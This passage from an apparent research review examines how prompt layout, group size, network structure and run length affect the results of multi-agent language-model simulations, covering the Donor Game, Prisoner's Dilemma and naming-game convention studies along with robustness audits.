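S_LLM is the size of the change in cooperation when two language-model agents play each other. S_fixed is the average size of the change against the four programs. A is positive if interaction amplified the effect and negative if it dampened it.

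Replacing the paragraph with the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 0.271 against the programs and by 0.752 against another GPT-5.2 agent. A, the difference between these changes, is therefore 0.481. Interaction also amplified the change for Claude (0.462) and Gemini (0.287). DeepSeek was the only model for which interaction reduced the change, from 0.101 to 0.013.

Reciprocity alone could amplify the effect of a layout change. Suppose an agent's chance of cooperating is higher by r after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. If a new layout directly lowers each agent's chance by d, each also cooperates less in response to the other, and the total drop eventually reaches d / (1 − r). With r at 0.64, a direct drop of 27 points grows to 75. This is a rough illustration, since Tit-for-Tat also reciprocates and ten rounds may be too few for the full effect.

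Reciprocity can also hide a difference between prompts. Against the programs, GPT-5.2 agents with the table cooperated less than those with the paragraph, by 58.9 percentage points on average, but between two GPT-5.2 agents the difference was only 1.2 percentage points. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported an earlier version of the experiment in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Against the program that always cooperates, agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. Cooperating with this program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the agents with the table must have defected almost every time and the others almost never. Yet two agents with the table cooperated with each other about 97 per cent of the time.

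Interaction dampened effects more often than it amplified them. The October study made twelve comparisons for each of four models, across persona, framing and record. Interaction amplified the effect in nine of the 48 cases and dampened it in 15, with no detectable difference in the other 24. For Claude, it dampened the effect in ten of the twelve comparisons. Many of these effects were small, and the confidence intervals are not corrected for the number of comparisons, so two or three of the 24 detected differences could be due to chance. The "butterfly effect" in the study's title therefore describes the most dramatic cases better than the typical one.

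A also combines the effect of interaction with any effect of a difference in the prompt. Agents facing a program read that their opponent follows a fixed policy, while agents facing another agent read that their opponent is a model with the same kind of prompt. An agent might cooperate in the second case because it expects a similar player to choose as it does, even before either has moved. This could explain why GPT-5.2 agents with the table exploited a program but not each other. An experimenter could separate the two effects by telling agents that they were playing another model when they were playing a program.

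### Wording under selection

Selection over generations could enlarge the effect of a difference in wording. Donor Game scores exaggerate differences in generosity, so even a ten-point effect would look large in the scores. If cooperation grows only in populations that start out generous enough, as Vallinder and Hughes suggest, a small initial difference could also determine whether a population succeeds. Agents might also inherit a layout, because a newcomer that reads its predecessors' advice in list form may write its own strategy as a list.

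Selection could also erase the difference by driving every population to the same outcome. Repeated rewriting could do the same if strategies end up much alike whatever their original wording. But this applies only to the text that agents rewrite. The rules of the game and the request for a new strategy stay the same, so any bias in their wording affects every generation.

No published study seems to have followed different layouts of the same persona through generations of selection and rewriting. The closest is *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, which compares three ways of asking a model for a strategy in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The direct prompt uses the language of game theory, the disguised prompt describes a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and the revised version has the model criticise and rewrite its answer to the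 direct prompt. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in each style.

These strategies then competed in populations of twelve agents. At each step, the program copied one agent, with higher earners more likely to be chosen, and removed another at random, until all the agents had the same attitude. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over when eight of the twelve agents were aggressive at the start. Each figure comes from 500 simulated populations. In the version with errors, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being switched to its opposite.

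| Model | No errors: direct, disguised, revised | With errors: direct, disguised, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12%, 32%, 59% | 60%, 64%, 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24%, 65%, 56% | 61%, 77%, 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36%, 60%, 62% | 63%, 70%, 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22%, 46%, 28% | 52%, 66%, 60% |

Without errors, prompt style changed Claude's result by 47 points. It also changed the ranking of the models. Claude's populations resisted aggressive agents best with the direct prompt but came third out of four with the revised one. With errors, the gap between Claude's three styles shrank to 4 points, probably because errors weakened selection. If attitudes made no difference to earnings, aggressive agents would take over 67 per cent of the time because they start with two-thirds of the places, and most of the results with errors are close to that figure.

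These percentages are less certain than the 500 populations make them look, because all the populations for one model and style draw on the same 75 strategies. The repetitions average out chance in selection but not in the writing of the strategies, so the result might change if Claude wrote another 75 from the same prompt. Agents also never rewrite their strategies between generations. The study shows that selection can preserve or hide differences between prompts, but because the three styles differ in content, it doesn't show what would happen to a difference in layout alone.

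A better test could borrow from *Mutation Without Variation*, a study of program rewriting. In that study, ChatGPT paraphrased one instruction in 50 ways, and a model then rewrote programs 300 times in a row under each version, starting from three different programs. An experimenter could similarly paraphrase the request for a new Donor Game strategy, run each version with and without selection, and see whether populations with different wordings diverge or converge.

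### The evidence for stability

Some results survive changes to an experiment. Claude's cooperation in the Donor Game, for example, still grew when Vallinder and Hughes changed the multiplier, although this altered the game and not its wording. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) write that rewording a prompt can shift the numbers that describe individual agents while the group's behaviour stays qualitatively similar. They did not test this because of the computing it would require, and cite an earlier study by the first author.

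For that study, De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed agents on a square grid, each in a state of yes or no. The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, tells it the states of its four neighbours and asks which state it would like to have. De Nobili then fits a formula to the answers:

log-odds of yes = 2(h + J × k)

k is the number of neighbours in the yes state minus the number in the no state, so it runs from −4 to 4. J measures how strongly agents follow their neighbours, and h measures their preference for yes regardless of the neighbours. In all three small open models that De Nobili tested, h was much larger than J. Llama 3.1 8B followed its neighbours most, with h at 2.8 and J at 0.35 at the lowest temperature. With these values, the formula predicts that a Llama agent would choose yes about 94 per cent of the time even if all four neighbours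 were in the no state. When nearly the whole grid turned to yes, the agents' shared preference explained most of the change, rather than their influence on one another.

The grid study gives less reason to think that results hold across prompt wordings than the later paper suggests. De Nobili lists strong dependence on the prompt as a limitation and says that in preliminary trials, changes to the prompt could "dramatically alter" the balance between J (agents' influence on one another) and h (their shared bias). This balance determines why agents agree. Two wordings could therefore both fill the grid with yes for different reasons, in which case the outcome would be robust to wording but the explanation would not.

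The later naming game helps explain when rewording should be harmless. This version keeps the classical rules, but the listener is a language model that sees its own list and the speaker's word, and its yes or no counts as a match or a mismatch. De Nobili and colleagues measure the probability π that the listener says yes to a word it already has, and the probability φ that it says yes to a new one. When only two words are left, the lead u of one over the other changes at the rate

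du/dt = (z / 2) × (3π − 2φ − 1) × u

where z is the share of agents that still have both words. The lead grows if 3π − 2φ − 1 is positive. In the classical game, π is 1 and φ is 0, which makes the expression 2. Mistral 7B stayed close to this value at every temperature, while Phi-3 14B had a value of about 1.25 at the lowest temperature because it often said no to words it already had. A change in wording that moved a model from 2 to 1.25 would slow agreement without preventing it, at least according to this formula. A change that made the expression negative could prevent it.

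De Nobili and colleagues' prompt asks the listener "Do we add w to the list?", where w is the word, but the program adds the word only if the listener says no. A model that took the question literally would say yes to every new word and no to every word it already had, so π would be 0, φ would be 1, and the expression would be −3. The researchers consider another wording equally legitimate, one that asks whether the word is already in the list. A model that answered this correctly would behave exactly as in the classical game. A model that took both questions literally would therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold under the two wordings, although the models they tested did not take the original question literally.

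### What a robustness audit varies

A robustness audit is a planned set of reruns that tests whether a result holds when prompts, models and other design choices change. Ye and colleagues list 13 kinds of change in TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). Eight alter the simulation itself, at the level of the agent, the interaction or the whole system. The other five alter only how the program presents the same information to the agents. The examples in the table apply TRAILS to the Donor Game.

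| Level | What the audit varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model, its goals, reasoning and memory | Replace Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a newer model |
| Interaction | Who acts when, what agents can see and do, and any outside intervention | Let agents choose their partners |
| System | The network, the rules of the environment, and the size and mix of the population | Start with 50 agents instead of twelve |
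| Presentation | The layout, order and wording of the same information | Show past donations as a table |

Before running the tests, researchers state their claim and decide how much the result may change before they abandon the claim. Ye and colleagues applied this procedure to the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably in their Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation fell sharply when only the layout of the persona changed, so they classified the claim as "implementation-sensitive".

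Ye and colleagues also audited a simulated social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions posted about AI regulation for 15 rounds. When the personas changed from lists to prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as posting or replying, 99.7 per cent of the time, but they interacted more with agents who held other opinions. Separation by opinion fell by 0.194 on a scale from 0, where opinions have no influence on who interacts with whom, to 1, where agents interact only with those who share their opinion. Ye and colleagues still called the claim that an echo chamber had formed "inconclusive", because they had not defined how strong the separation had to be.

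An audit's own results may not be stable. In the May version, showing GPT-5.2 agents up to ten posts instead of five raised the same measure of separation by a statistically significant 0.030. In the October version, the increase was 0.001. Correcting for multiple tests can change whether a difference is significant but not its size, so either the later runs came out differently or something else in the simulation had changed.

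Cost limits how much anyone can test. If each of the 13 kinds of change had one alternative, testing them one at a time would take 14 versions, including the original. With 30 runs each, the 420 runs would cost about $4,300 at the price Vallinder and Hughes paid for Claude. Testing one change at a time would also miss cases in which two changes matter only together. Testing every combination, also at 30 runs each, would take 8,192 versions and about $2.5 million. Simulations of large groups cost more, and the grid study needed about a billion model calls for a single main prompt.

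In their May paper, Ye and colleagues answer the objection about cost. They recommend starting with the changes most likely to affect the mechanism behind a claim, testing several alternatives instead of two, and using several model families before making claims about language-model agents in general. They also ask researchers to report what they didn't test. Ye and colleagues expect less of exploratory work than of policy advice.

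Researchers could save computation by testing many wordings on single decisions and running full simulations only for those that make a difference. De Nobili and colleagues propose measuring π and φ in this way. But this shortcut can miss wordings that matter when agents interact. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, replacing the paragraph with the list changed Gemini's cooperation by only 7.0 points against the programs, but by 35.7 points between two Gemini agents. A researcher who dropped every wording with an effect below ten points against the programs would have missed this one. Short games between two agents would be a safer filter, and each takes only 20 calls.

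### Wording as a nuisance or part of the sample

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to a simulation by whether they have a counterpart in the society under study. People's social networks differ, so if a result depends on the network, researchers can restrict their claim to certain networks. Writing an agent's personality as a bullet list has no counterpart in people, so a result that depends on that format is an artefact. Researchers who simulate people should therefore try to eliminate the effects of wording.

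For deployed agents, by contrast, prompt layout has a counterpart in the target population, because developers write real prompts as paragraphs, lists and tables. An agent that defects in an experiment because its prompt contains a list might also do so at work. If the effect also appears with realistic tasks and longer prompts, the GPT-5.2 result would be a finding about which agents cooperate. The wording itself can even evolve. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, the agents differed only in their system prompts, so selection could work only because differences in wording changed their behavior.

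If the target is a population of agents with many different prompts, researchers need a sample of prompts as well as repeated runs. Suppose that average results differ between wordings with a standard deviation of σ_w, and that runs with the same wording differ with a standard deviation of σ_r. With W wordings and R runs of each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(σ_w² / W + σ_r² / (W × R))

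More runs of the same wording reduce only the chance variation between runs, not the variation between wordings. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2, 23.0 and about 97 per cent of the time under the three persona layouts, a standard deviation of about 43 points. Three layouts are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they illustrate the problem. If runs with the same wording have a standard deviation of about 20 points, 30 runs of one wording leave a standard error of about 43 points. Using the same number of runs to test 30 wordings once each reduces it to about 9. Repeated runs are still necessary to find out which wordings change the result, since one run can't separate the effect of a wording from chance.

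The average may not be the most useful figure, however. GPT-5.2's average over the three layouts is about 73 per cent, which is not close to the result for any one of them. A company that gives thousands of agents the same prompt needs the result for that prompt, not an average over other companies' prompts. Predicting what happens when agents from many companies meet requires the whole distribution, and experiments that pair agents with different prompts. In Ye and colleagues' pairs, both agents always had the same layout. Two agents with paragraphs nearly always cooperated and two with lists mostly defected, but we can't tell from this whether an agent with a paragraph would make one with a list more cooperative or start defecting too.

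The hardest part of measuring the effect of prompt wording is choosing which prompts to test. Fifty paraphrases by ChatGPT may be less varied than the prompts that 50 companies would write, and a sample of published prompts would leave out those that companies keep private. Testing equal numbers of prompts written as paragraphs, lists and tables would also be arbitrary unless developers use the three formats equally often. Researchers could reduce the problem by reporting results separately for each kind of prompt, so that anyone who later learned how common each kind was could calculate a weighted average. This would work for populations whose agents all have similar prompts, but mixed populations would need their own experiments.

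## How group size, composition and network change the outcome

The Donor Game has 12 agents and the standard naming game has 24. In both, the agents in a group normally all run on the same model, and in the naming game any agent can meet any other. Deployed populations may be much larger, mix several models, and contain agents that deal with only a few others. Most of the evidence on how much these differences matter comes from the naming game, because a shortcut lets researchers simulate it with very large groups.

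### Simulating from a table of probabilities

Simulating large groups directly takes a lot of computation. If 10,000 agents each play a hundred rounds, the language model has to answer a million prompts, and a thousand runs would take a billion. Flint, Aiello and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the earlier convention experiment, avoid this computation in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026).

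An agent in the naming game chooses a word based on its log of the last five rounds. Flint and colleagues allow only two words, so each round in the log can take four forms, depending on what the agent and its partner chose. That makes four possible logs after one round, 16 after two and 1,024 after five, or 1,365 in total, including the shorter logs and the empty one. The researchers make a table of the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words for each log. The simulation then draws every agent's choice from this table instead of calling the model again.

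To validate the method, the researchers had Microsoft's Phi-4 choose between "his" and "her" 1,000 times for each of the 64 three-round logs. Its answers differed significantly from the stored probabilities in four cases, and chance alone would produce about three. The 2025 preprint of the study also compares simulated groups with groups of live models, for two word pairs with Phi-4 and one with Llama 3.1. The results were close, but each point for the live groups came from only 50 runs with Phi-4 and 20 with Llama, with margins of error of up to 14 and 22 percentage points. The comparison could therefore have revealed only large discrepancies.

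The method suits only very simple games. A five-round log could take about ten billion forms with ten words instead of two, and a ten-round log with two words could take 1.4 million. The agent also has to name its word before giving a reason, because the probabilities would otherwise depend on any reasoning that came first. A table like this therefore can't represent an agent that reasons at length before it acts. Flint and colleagues gave every agent in a population the same table, although the method would allow a mixture.

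### How groups depart from their members' preferences

Flint and colleagues tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) on eleven pairs of words with social associations, such as "man" and "woman". For each model and word pair, they simulated a thousand groups of 24 agents and compared the winning words with the choices of single agents that had no history.

Interaction changed the agents' preferences in three ways. It sometimes amplified a preference, as when Llama groups choosing between "American" and "Mexican" settled on "Mexican" more often than single agents chose it. It could create a preference where single agents had none, as when Llama groups and GPT-4o groups both came to favour "African" over "White". It could also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but Llama groups settled on "gay".

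Simple programmed agents with a fixed preference for one word only amplify that preference. The other two effects must therefore come from how a language model responds to its log, and this response differs between models. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of QwQ and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

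Flint and colleagues call such outcomes collective misalignment, meaning only that the group's choice differs from what its members individually prefer. They make no claim about whether the choice conflicts with human values.

### From likely to certain

For every model and word pair, the favoured word won a larger share of runs as the group grew, and above some threshold it won every run that ended in agreement. The threshold was two agents when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 when QwQ chose between "Black" and "White". Group size could also determine the direction of the bias, since Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

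GPT-4o's choice between "White" and "African" shows the usual progression. The middle column of the table gives the published results (the preprint had 62.6 per cent for the smallest group). The last column gives the results of a simple approximation. Chance variation in the share of agents using a word shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a steady push towards one word becomes larger relative to chance. If N is the number of agents and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the favoured word should win a share of about

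Φ(a√N)

of the runs. The constant a measures the strength of the push. Fitting it to the result for ten agents gives 0.184.

| Agents | Runs won by "African" | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 63% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 72% (fitted) |
| 100 | 98.1% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

By the same formula, "African" would win about 74 per cent of runs with 12 agents and 82 per cent with 24. A researcher who ran ten groups of 24 would probably see "White" win once or twice and conclude that either convention could form, although only "African" forms in a population of a thousand.

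Weak biases are easier to miss. Suppose that the favoured word wins 99.9 per cent of runs with 10,000 agents. By the formula, it would then win about 56 per cent of runs with 24 agents, and it would take more than 500 runs to distinguish this reliably from an even split. A small group can therefore look unbiased even if a large group of the same agents would nearly always choose the same word.

### Fixed points and basins of attraction

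To explain why large groups become predictable, Flint and colleagues use a mean-field equation, which physicists use to describe very large populations in which chance averages out. It follows the share of agents that have each possible log:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose log is k. The first term on the right is negative because agents leave log k when they play another round, which adds an entry and may push out the oldest. The double sum counts the agents that arrive at log k. An agent with log i meets one with log j at a rate of xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability, taken from the table, that the first agent has log k afterwards. For example, if two agents with empty logs each choose "African" half the time, each has a one in four chance of getting a log that shows "African" for both players.

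A fixed point is a set of shares that no longer changes. It is stable if small deviations die out and unstable if they grow. For most models and word pairs, the only fixed points found were the two in which every log contains only the same word. According to the preprint's calculations, agreement on "African" is stable for Llama, but agreement on "White" is unstable, so a few stray choices would start a Llama population moving away from it. Such instability would also explain why Llama 3.1 groups in the earlier convention experiment abandoned the letter Q although no agent was committed to replacing it.

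For GPT-4o, both "White" and "African" are stable, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. The set of starting points that lead to a fixed point is called its basin of attraction. A population of GPT-4o agents with empty logs starts in the basin of "African". A few early matches on "White" can move a group of three into the other basin, but chance variation is too small to move a group of a thousand.

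The certainty about what large populations will do therefore applies to those that start without a history. A large GPT-4o population that already used "White" would keep using it. Deployed agents may inherit logs, instructions or shared files from earlier work. In that case, a simulation that starts with empty memories would predict the wrong convention, even with the right model and number of agents.

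Two Llama cases, the word pairs "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", do not fit the general pattern. Small groups could agree on one word from a pair, but large groups never did. They kept using both words because neither word was fully stable as a convention. Someone extrapolating from the small groups would have predicted a convention that a large population can't form.

### How long agreement takes

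Flint and colleagues measure time in population rounds, each with as many meetings as there are agents. In groups of intermediate size, the typical time to agreement grew with the logarithm of the number of agents, and above the threshold it levelled off. If this held for all games, large populations would take only slightly longer to agree than small ones.

It probably depends on how many words are in play. De Nobili and colleagues, whose listeners answer yes or no to a proposed word, let agents invent names from a pool of 10,000 English words. A large group must then discard many names before it can agree on one. In the classical version of this game, the total number of meetings t grows with the number of agents N as

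t ∝ N^β

where β is 1.5. For language models, the average exponent was 1.28 with Mistral 7B, 1.59 with Phi-3 14B and 1.61 with Llama 3.1 8B. Small differences in the exponent matter a great deal when one extrapolates. Going from 100 to 10,000 agents would multiply the number of meetings by about 360 with Mistral's exponent and by about 1,660 with Llama's. Llama's exponent also rose from about 1.3 to 2.0 as the researchers raised the sampling temperature.

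De Nobili and colleagues tested only groups of 50 to 150 agents, because each meeting required a call to the model. They warn that this range is too narrow to establish how the time grows in much larger groups.

Their results contain another sign that agreement in a small group may not carry over to a larger one. At the highest temperature, when Phi-3 was offered a word it already had, it accepted the word only about 30 per cent of the time. Under the mean-field theory for two competing words, this must happen more than a third of the time for one word to win in a very large population. Groups of up to 150 Phi-3 agents agreed anyway, so either the theory leaves out something important or a much larger group would stay divided.

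An earlier study by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, which De Nobili and colleagues cite, found that agents could agree on an arbitrary choice only below a critical group size, which depended on the model. Those agents could see the state of the whole population, while agents in the naming game see only their own meetings. Adding agents can therefore make agreement more predictable in one design and impossible in another.

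### Who can meet whom

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (October 2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues placed agents on networks where they could meet only their neighbours. They reused the stored tables for the four models and eleven word pairs, with populations of 1,000 to 100,000. In one network every agent had four neighbours, in another most agents had few but some hubs had up to a hundred, and a third fell between these two. They compared these networks with the fully mixed population.

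Sparse networks usually slowed agreement. With 10,000 agents and four neighbours each, QwQ populations took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as when everyone could meet. With 16 neighbours, no word pair took more than 1.8 times as long. GPT-4o and Phi-4 showed the same tendency, but Llama did not for most word pairs.

The network seldom changed the winning word. The same word won most runs on every network in 40 of 42 cases, excluding two Llama pairs that never agreed when everyone could meet. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When everyone could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and all of them with 100,000. The winner between "tall" and "short" reversed in a similar way. Chance in small groups can't explain these reversals, because they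 became stronger as the population grew.

A fixed network also made agreement possible in one case where it had failed. Llama populations choosing between "old" and "young" never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each agent kept the same four neighbours throughout. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, still with four per agent, agreement disappeared again. The agents therefore needed lasting relationships, which let them build up local agreement that could then spread.

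Live models show network effects too, though in much smaller groups. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had 16 agents play the naming game on eight networks in which each agent had three neighbours. According to De Nobili and colleagues' summary, a longer memory slowed agreement in decentralised networks, but in centralised ones it made groups settle sooner into fragments with different conventions. The effect of memory therefore can't be inferred from a single network.

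Networks matter more for how easily committed agents, which always use the rival word, can overturn an established convention. The table shows the share of the 10,000 agents that had to be committed to overturn it, taking the median over word pairs. The preferred word is the one that wins when any two agents can meet.

| Model | To overturn the preferred word: all can meet | Four neighbours | To overturn the other word: all can meet | Four neighbours |
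|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A fully mixed simulation would make a Phi-4 convention look more than twice as secure as it is on the sparse network, but would make Llama's preferred words look less secure than they are there. The position of the committed agents made an even larger difference. On the network with hubs, the median share was 3 per cent when they occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed randomly and 35 per cent when they had the fewest neighbours. A fully mixed simulation can't reveal this weakness because it has no hubs.

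### Copies of one model

Each of these populations consists of copies of a single model. Two agents with the same log therefore choose each option with the same probability, and any difference between their choices is due to chance. Chance differences average out in a large group, but lasting ones, such as those between models or between companies' prompts, do not.

Such differences can decide the outcome even when the average stays the same. Wu and colleagues cite the threshold models of the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which people join in once enough others have. Suppose that each of 100 agents gives up a convention once a certain number of others have. If that number is 50 for every agent, nobody gives it up. If the numbers instead run from 0 to 99, with one agent at each, the average is almost the same, but the first agent switches unprompted, which leads the second to switch, and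 so on until everyone has.

Nine of the 21 simulations that Wu and colleagues reviewed addressed questions that depend heavily on differences between individuals, such as those about tipping points or how opinions spread out. Only four of these nine compared both the average and the spread with an outside benchmark. Two, which dealt with market dynamics and the polarisation of opinion, used no benchmark. Assigning agents different personas does not guarantee different behaviour. Wu and colleagues cite an evacuation simulation in which agents moved in surprisingly similar ways despite their personas.

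The review concerns simulations of people. For deployed agents, the relevant differences are those between the agents companies use, and these may be wide. Bin Tareaf tested how many committed agents it took to overturn an established name in groups of 24. Two of the twelve models switched when 20 per cent of the group was committed, five switched only at 30 per cent or more, and two others kept the name at every share tested. If a group contained several of these models, those that switch easily might lead the others to switch, as in the threshold example, or those that resist might keep the whole group from switching. We can't tell which would happen from tests of each model on its own.

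Vallinder's informal trial of a mixed Donor Game population, which scored little better than GPT-4o alone, suggests the same. A systematic test in the naming game would take little compute. Half the agents could draw their choices from QwQ's table, which leads to "her", and half from GPT-4o's, which leads to "his". Changing the proportions would show whether the majority determines the convention or whether one model's choice usually prevails. If a small minority of one model could determine the convention, a company's tests of its own agents would be a poor guide to what happens when they meet other companies' agents.

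### When a small group is a good guide

A result from 12 or 24 agents is most likely to carry over when it concerns the direction of an effect and is already lopsided. If one word wins 38 of 40 runs with 24 agents, the naming game results suggest that it will also win in a larger population of the same agents, provided that the agents start without a history and can reach agreement in the larger population. The network evidence is also somewhat reassuring, because the winner changed in only two of 42 cases.

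Percentages carry over much less well from small groups to large ones. A convention that wins in 80 per cent of small groups may win in every large one. Outcomes also vary more among small groups, so a convention that can form among 24 agents may be unable to form among 1,000. The time to agreement and the number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depend too much on the simulation's design to be extrapolated to larger groups without further tests.

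Researchers can test whether group size matters by repeating an experiment at several sizes. In the GPT-4o example, the approximation predicts "African" as the outcome in about 74 per cent of runs with 12 agents, 82 per cent with 24 and 90 per cent with 48. A steady rise like this suggests that the small group is not yet representative. A flat result is more reassuring, but less so near 50 per cent, because a weak bias may become detectable only with thousands of agents. Researchers can also use the stored tables in the mean-field equation to predict the outcome in a very large population, then check how closely smaller groups approach it.

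### Why conventions do not settle the matter for cooperation

Agents in the naming game have no conflict of interest. Once everyone uses the same word, an agent that switches only loses points. But in the Donor Game, an agent in a generous population can keep its resources and still receive donations. The fact that a large group reliably agrees on a word is therefore no reason to expect it to cooperate reliably.

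Indirect reciprocity also depends on group size. It works only if donors know their recipients' records often enough, and in a large population they may rarely have heard of one another. The Donor Game does not capture this problem because the program supplies the recipient's recent history however many agents there are. Enlarging the population without making this information scarcer would leave out one of the main reasons cooperation might fail at scale.

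There is also no obvious way to enlarge the rest of the game. New agents read the strategies of all the survivors, which is manageable with six but not with 500. The experimenter would have to decide whose strategies each newcomer reads, which changes how strategies spread. A table of 1,365 logs can't replace the model either, because agents write their strategies as free text.

Findings on cooperation suggest that results from pairs and groups can differ. Wu and colleagues contrast some two-player experiments, in which models were very cooperative, with a study by Piatti and colleagues, in which most models failed to manage a common resource sustainably. Wu and colleagues give the change from pairs to groups as one possible reason, along with differences in the games, prompts and models.

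In the preprint, Flint and colleagues expected similar size effects in cooperation, but in the published paper they say only that nobody can assume these effects are negligible without testing. Flint told Quadir, who reported on the study for City St George's, University of London, that there was "no reason to think collusion, deception or cooperation are immune to size effects".

If the Donor Game behaves like the naming game in this respect, Claude's three successes in five runs are hard to interpret. Chance may have decided which groups of twelve cooperated, and in a much larger population cooperation might grow every time or never. A success rate near one half is the least informative about which would happen. Running the game with 12, 24 and 48 agents would show whether the rate moves towards 0% or 100% as groups get larger. At the original prices, ten Claude runs of each size would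 cost at least $715, and probably more, because newcomers in the larger groups would have more advice to read.

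## What short runs leave unseen

A population that still cooperates in the tenth generation of the Donor Game may be stable, or its cooperation may be declining too slowly to fail before the experiment ends. Several Gemini populations improved and then collapsed within ten generations, so rising donations do not rule out a later fall.

In a population without free riders, agents that give to everybody could gradually replace more selective donors. The population would look as generous as before, but a free rider that appeared in the thirtieth generation would meet much less resistance than one in the third.

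### How much 27 generation changes rule out

Each of the three successful Claude runs had nine changes of generation, which makes 27 without a collapse. Suppose that a cooperating population has the same chance r of collapsing at every change, whatever happened before. The chance of seeing no collapse in 27 changes is then

(1 − r)²⁷

If the collapse rate were 10.5 per cent per generation, the short runs would have a 5 per cent chance of showing no collapses, so 10.5 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. At that rate, a population would have about one chance in 59,000 of surviving the 99 generation changes in a 100-generation run. The data are also compatible with a collapse rate of zero.

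Even this bound is probably too favourable. We count these three runs as successes because they ended well. If a Claude population had risen and then collapsed, we would have counted it as a failure and left it out of the calculation.

To show with the same confidence that a population has at least an even chance of lasting 100 generations, researchers would need 428 generation changes without a collapse. That would take 48 runs of the original length and cost about $490 at the price Vallinder and Hughes paid for Claude. But many short runs can replace a few long ones only if the collapse rate is constant. It might fall as selection removes fragile strategies, or rise as indiscriminate givers accumulate. If populations never collapsed in their first 20 generations but often did afterwards, a thousand ten-generation runs would show no collapses. The changes within a run are also probably not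 independent, because each generation takes its strategies from the last, so nine changes in one run provide less information than one change in each of nine runs.

### How a settled convention can change

Game theorists worked out in the early 1990s what happens to conventions over very long periods if people occasionally make mistakes. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) models players who know only some of other people's past choices and choose the best reply to those. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) model a population in which strategies spread according to their current success, while random mutations keep disturbing it. Because the mistakes or mutations never stop, the population eventually leaves any convention. But if they are very rare, it typically spends almost all its time in one convention, which Young calls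 stochastically stable.

In a small example, agents choose between conventions A and B in every round. Two agents that match on A earn 2 points each, two that match on B earn 1 point each, and a mismatch earns nothing. A is therefore the better choice if more than a third of the group uses it. Each agent picks the better choice based on what the group did in the last round, but 5 per cent of the time it picks the other one by mistake.

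If ten agents are using B, at least four have to make a mistake in the same round before the rest find it worthwhile to switch. The chance of this is about 0.1 per cent per round, so the average wait is about 970 rounds. Returning from A to B takes at least seven simultaneous mistakes, and the average wait is 12 million rounds. Wherever the group starts, it will spend 99.99 per cent of its time on A in the long run.

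| Agents | Simultaneous mistakes needed to leave B | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 970 rounds |
| 20 | 7 | 29,000 rounds |
| 40 | 14 | 240 million rounds |

A researcher who started ten agents on B and watched them for 100 rounds would see no switch in about 90 per cent of runs, and might conclude that B was stable. With 40 agents, B still loses in the long run, but the switch takes so long that the starting point matters more than the theory's prediction.

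### Whether the theory fits language models

The waits depend heavily on how often agents make mistakes. Raising the error rate in the example from 5 to 10 per cent cuts the ten-agent wait from 970 rounds to 78. In the convention experiment of Flint Ashery and colleagues, when a letter had just worked, agents abandoned it only 0.6 per cent of the time. At that rate, ten agents would wait almost four million rounds. The sampling temperature can change the rate, but De Nobili and colleagues found that its effect depends on the model.

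Language models are less steady in some other tasks. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares them with people in a game where a group's guesses have to converge on a target. People changed their guesses less as the group got closer, and 19 per cent of players in large human groups never changed theirs. Every language-model agent changed its guess at least once, and some did so in every round. These changes are not necessarily mistakes, since the group may still need to correct its total, but anyone applying the theory to agents has to measure the agents' error rate in the task they are using.

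The example also assumes that mistakes are equally common under both conventions. Suppose instead that each of ten agents errs 1 per cent of the time when B prevails and 10 per cent of the time when A does. Leaving B still requires fewer simultaneous mistakes, but it now takes 500,000 rounds on average, compared with 110,000 for leaving A. The group would spend about 82 per cent of its time on B, even though B has the lower payoff. Language models may well have such asymmetries, since Llama 3.1 groups abandoned one letter spontaneously but kept another.

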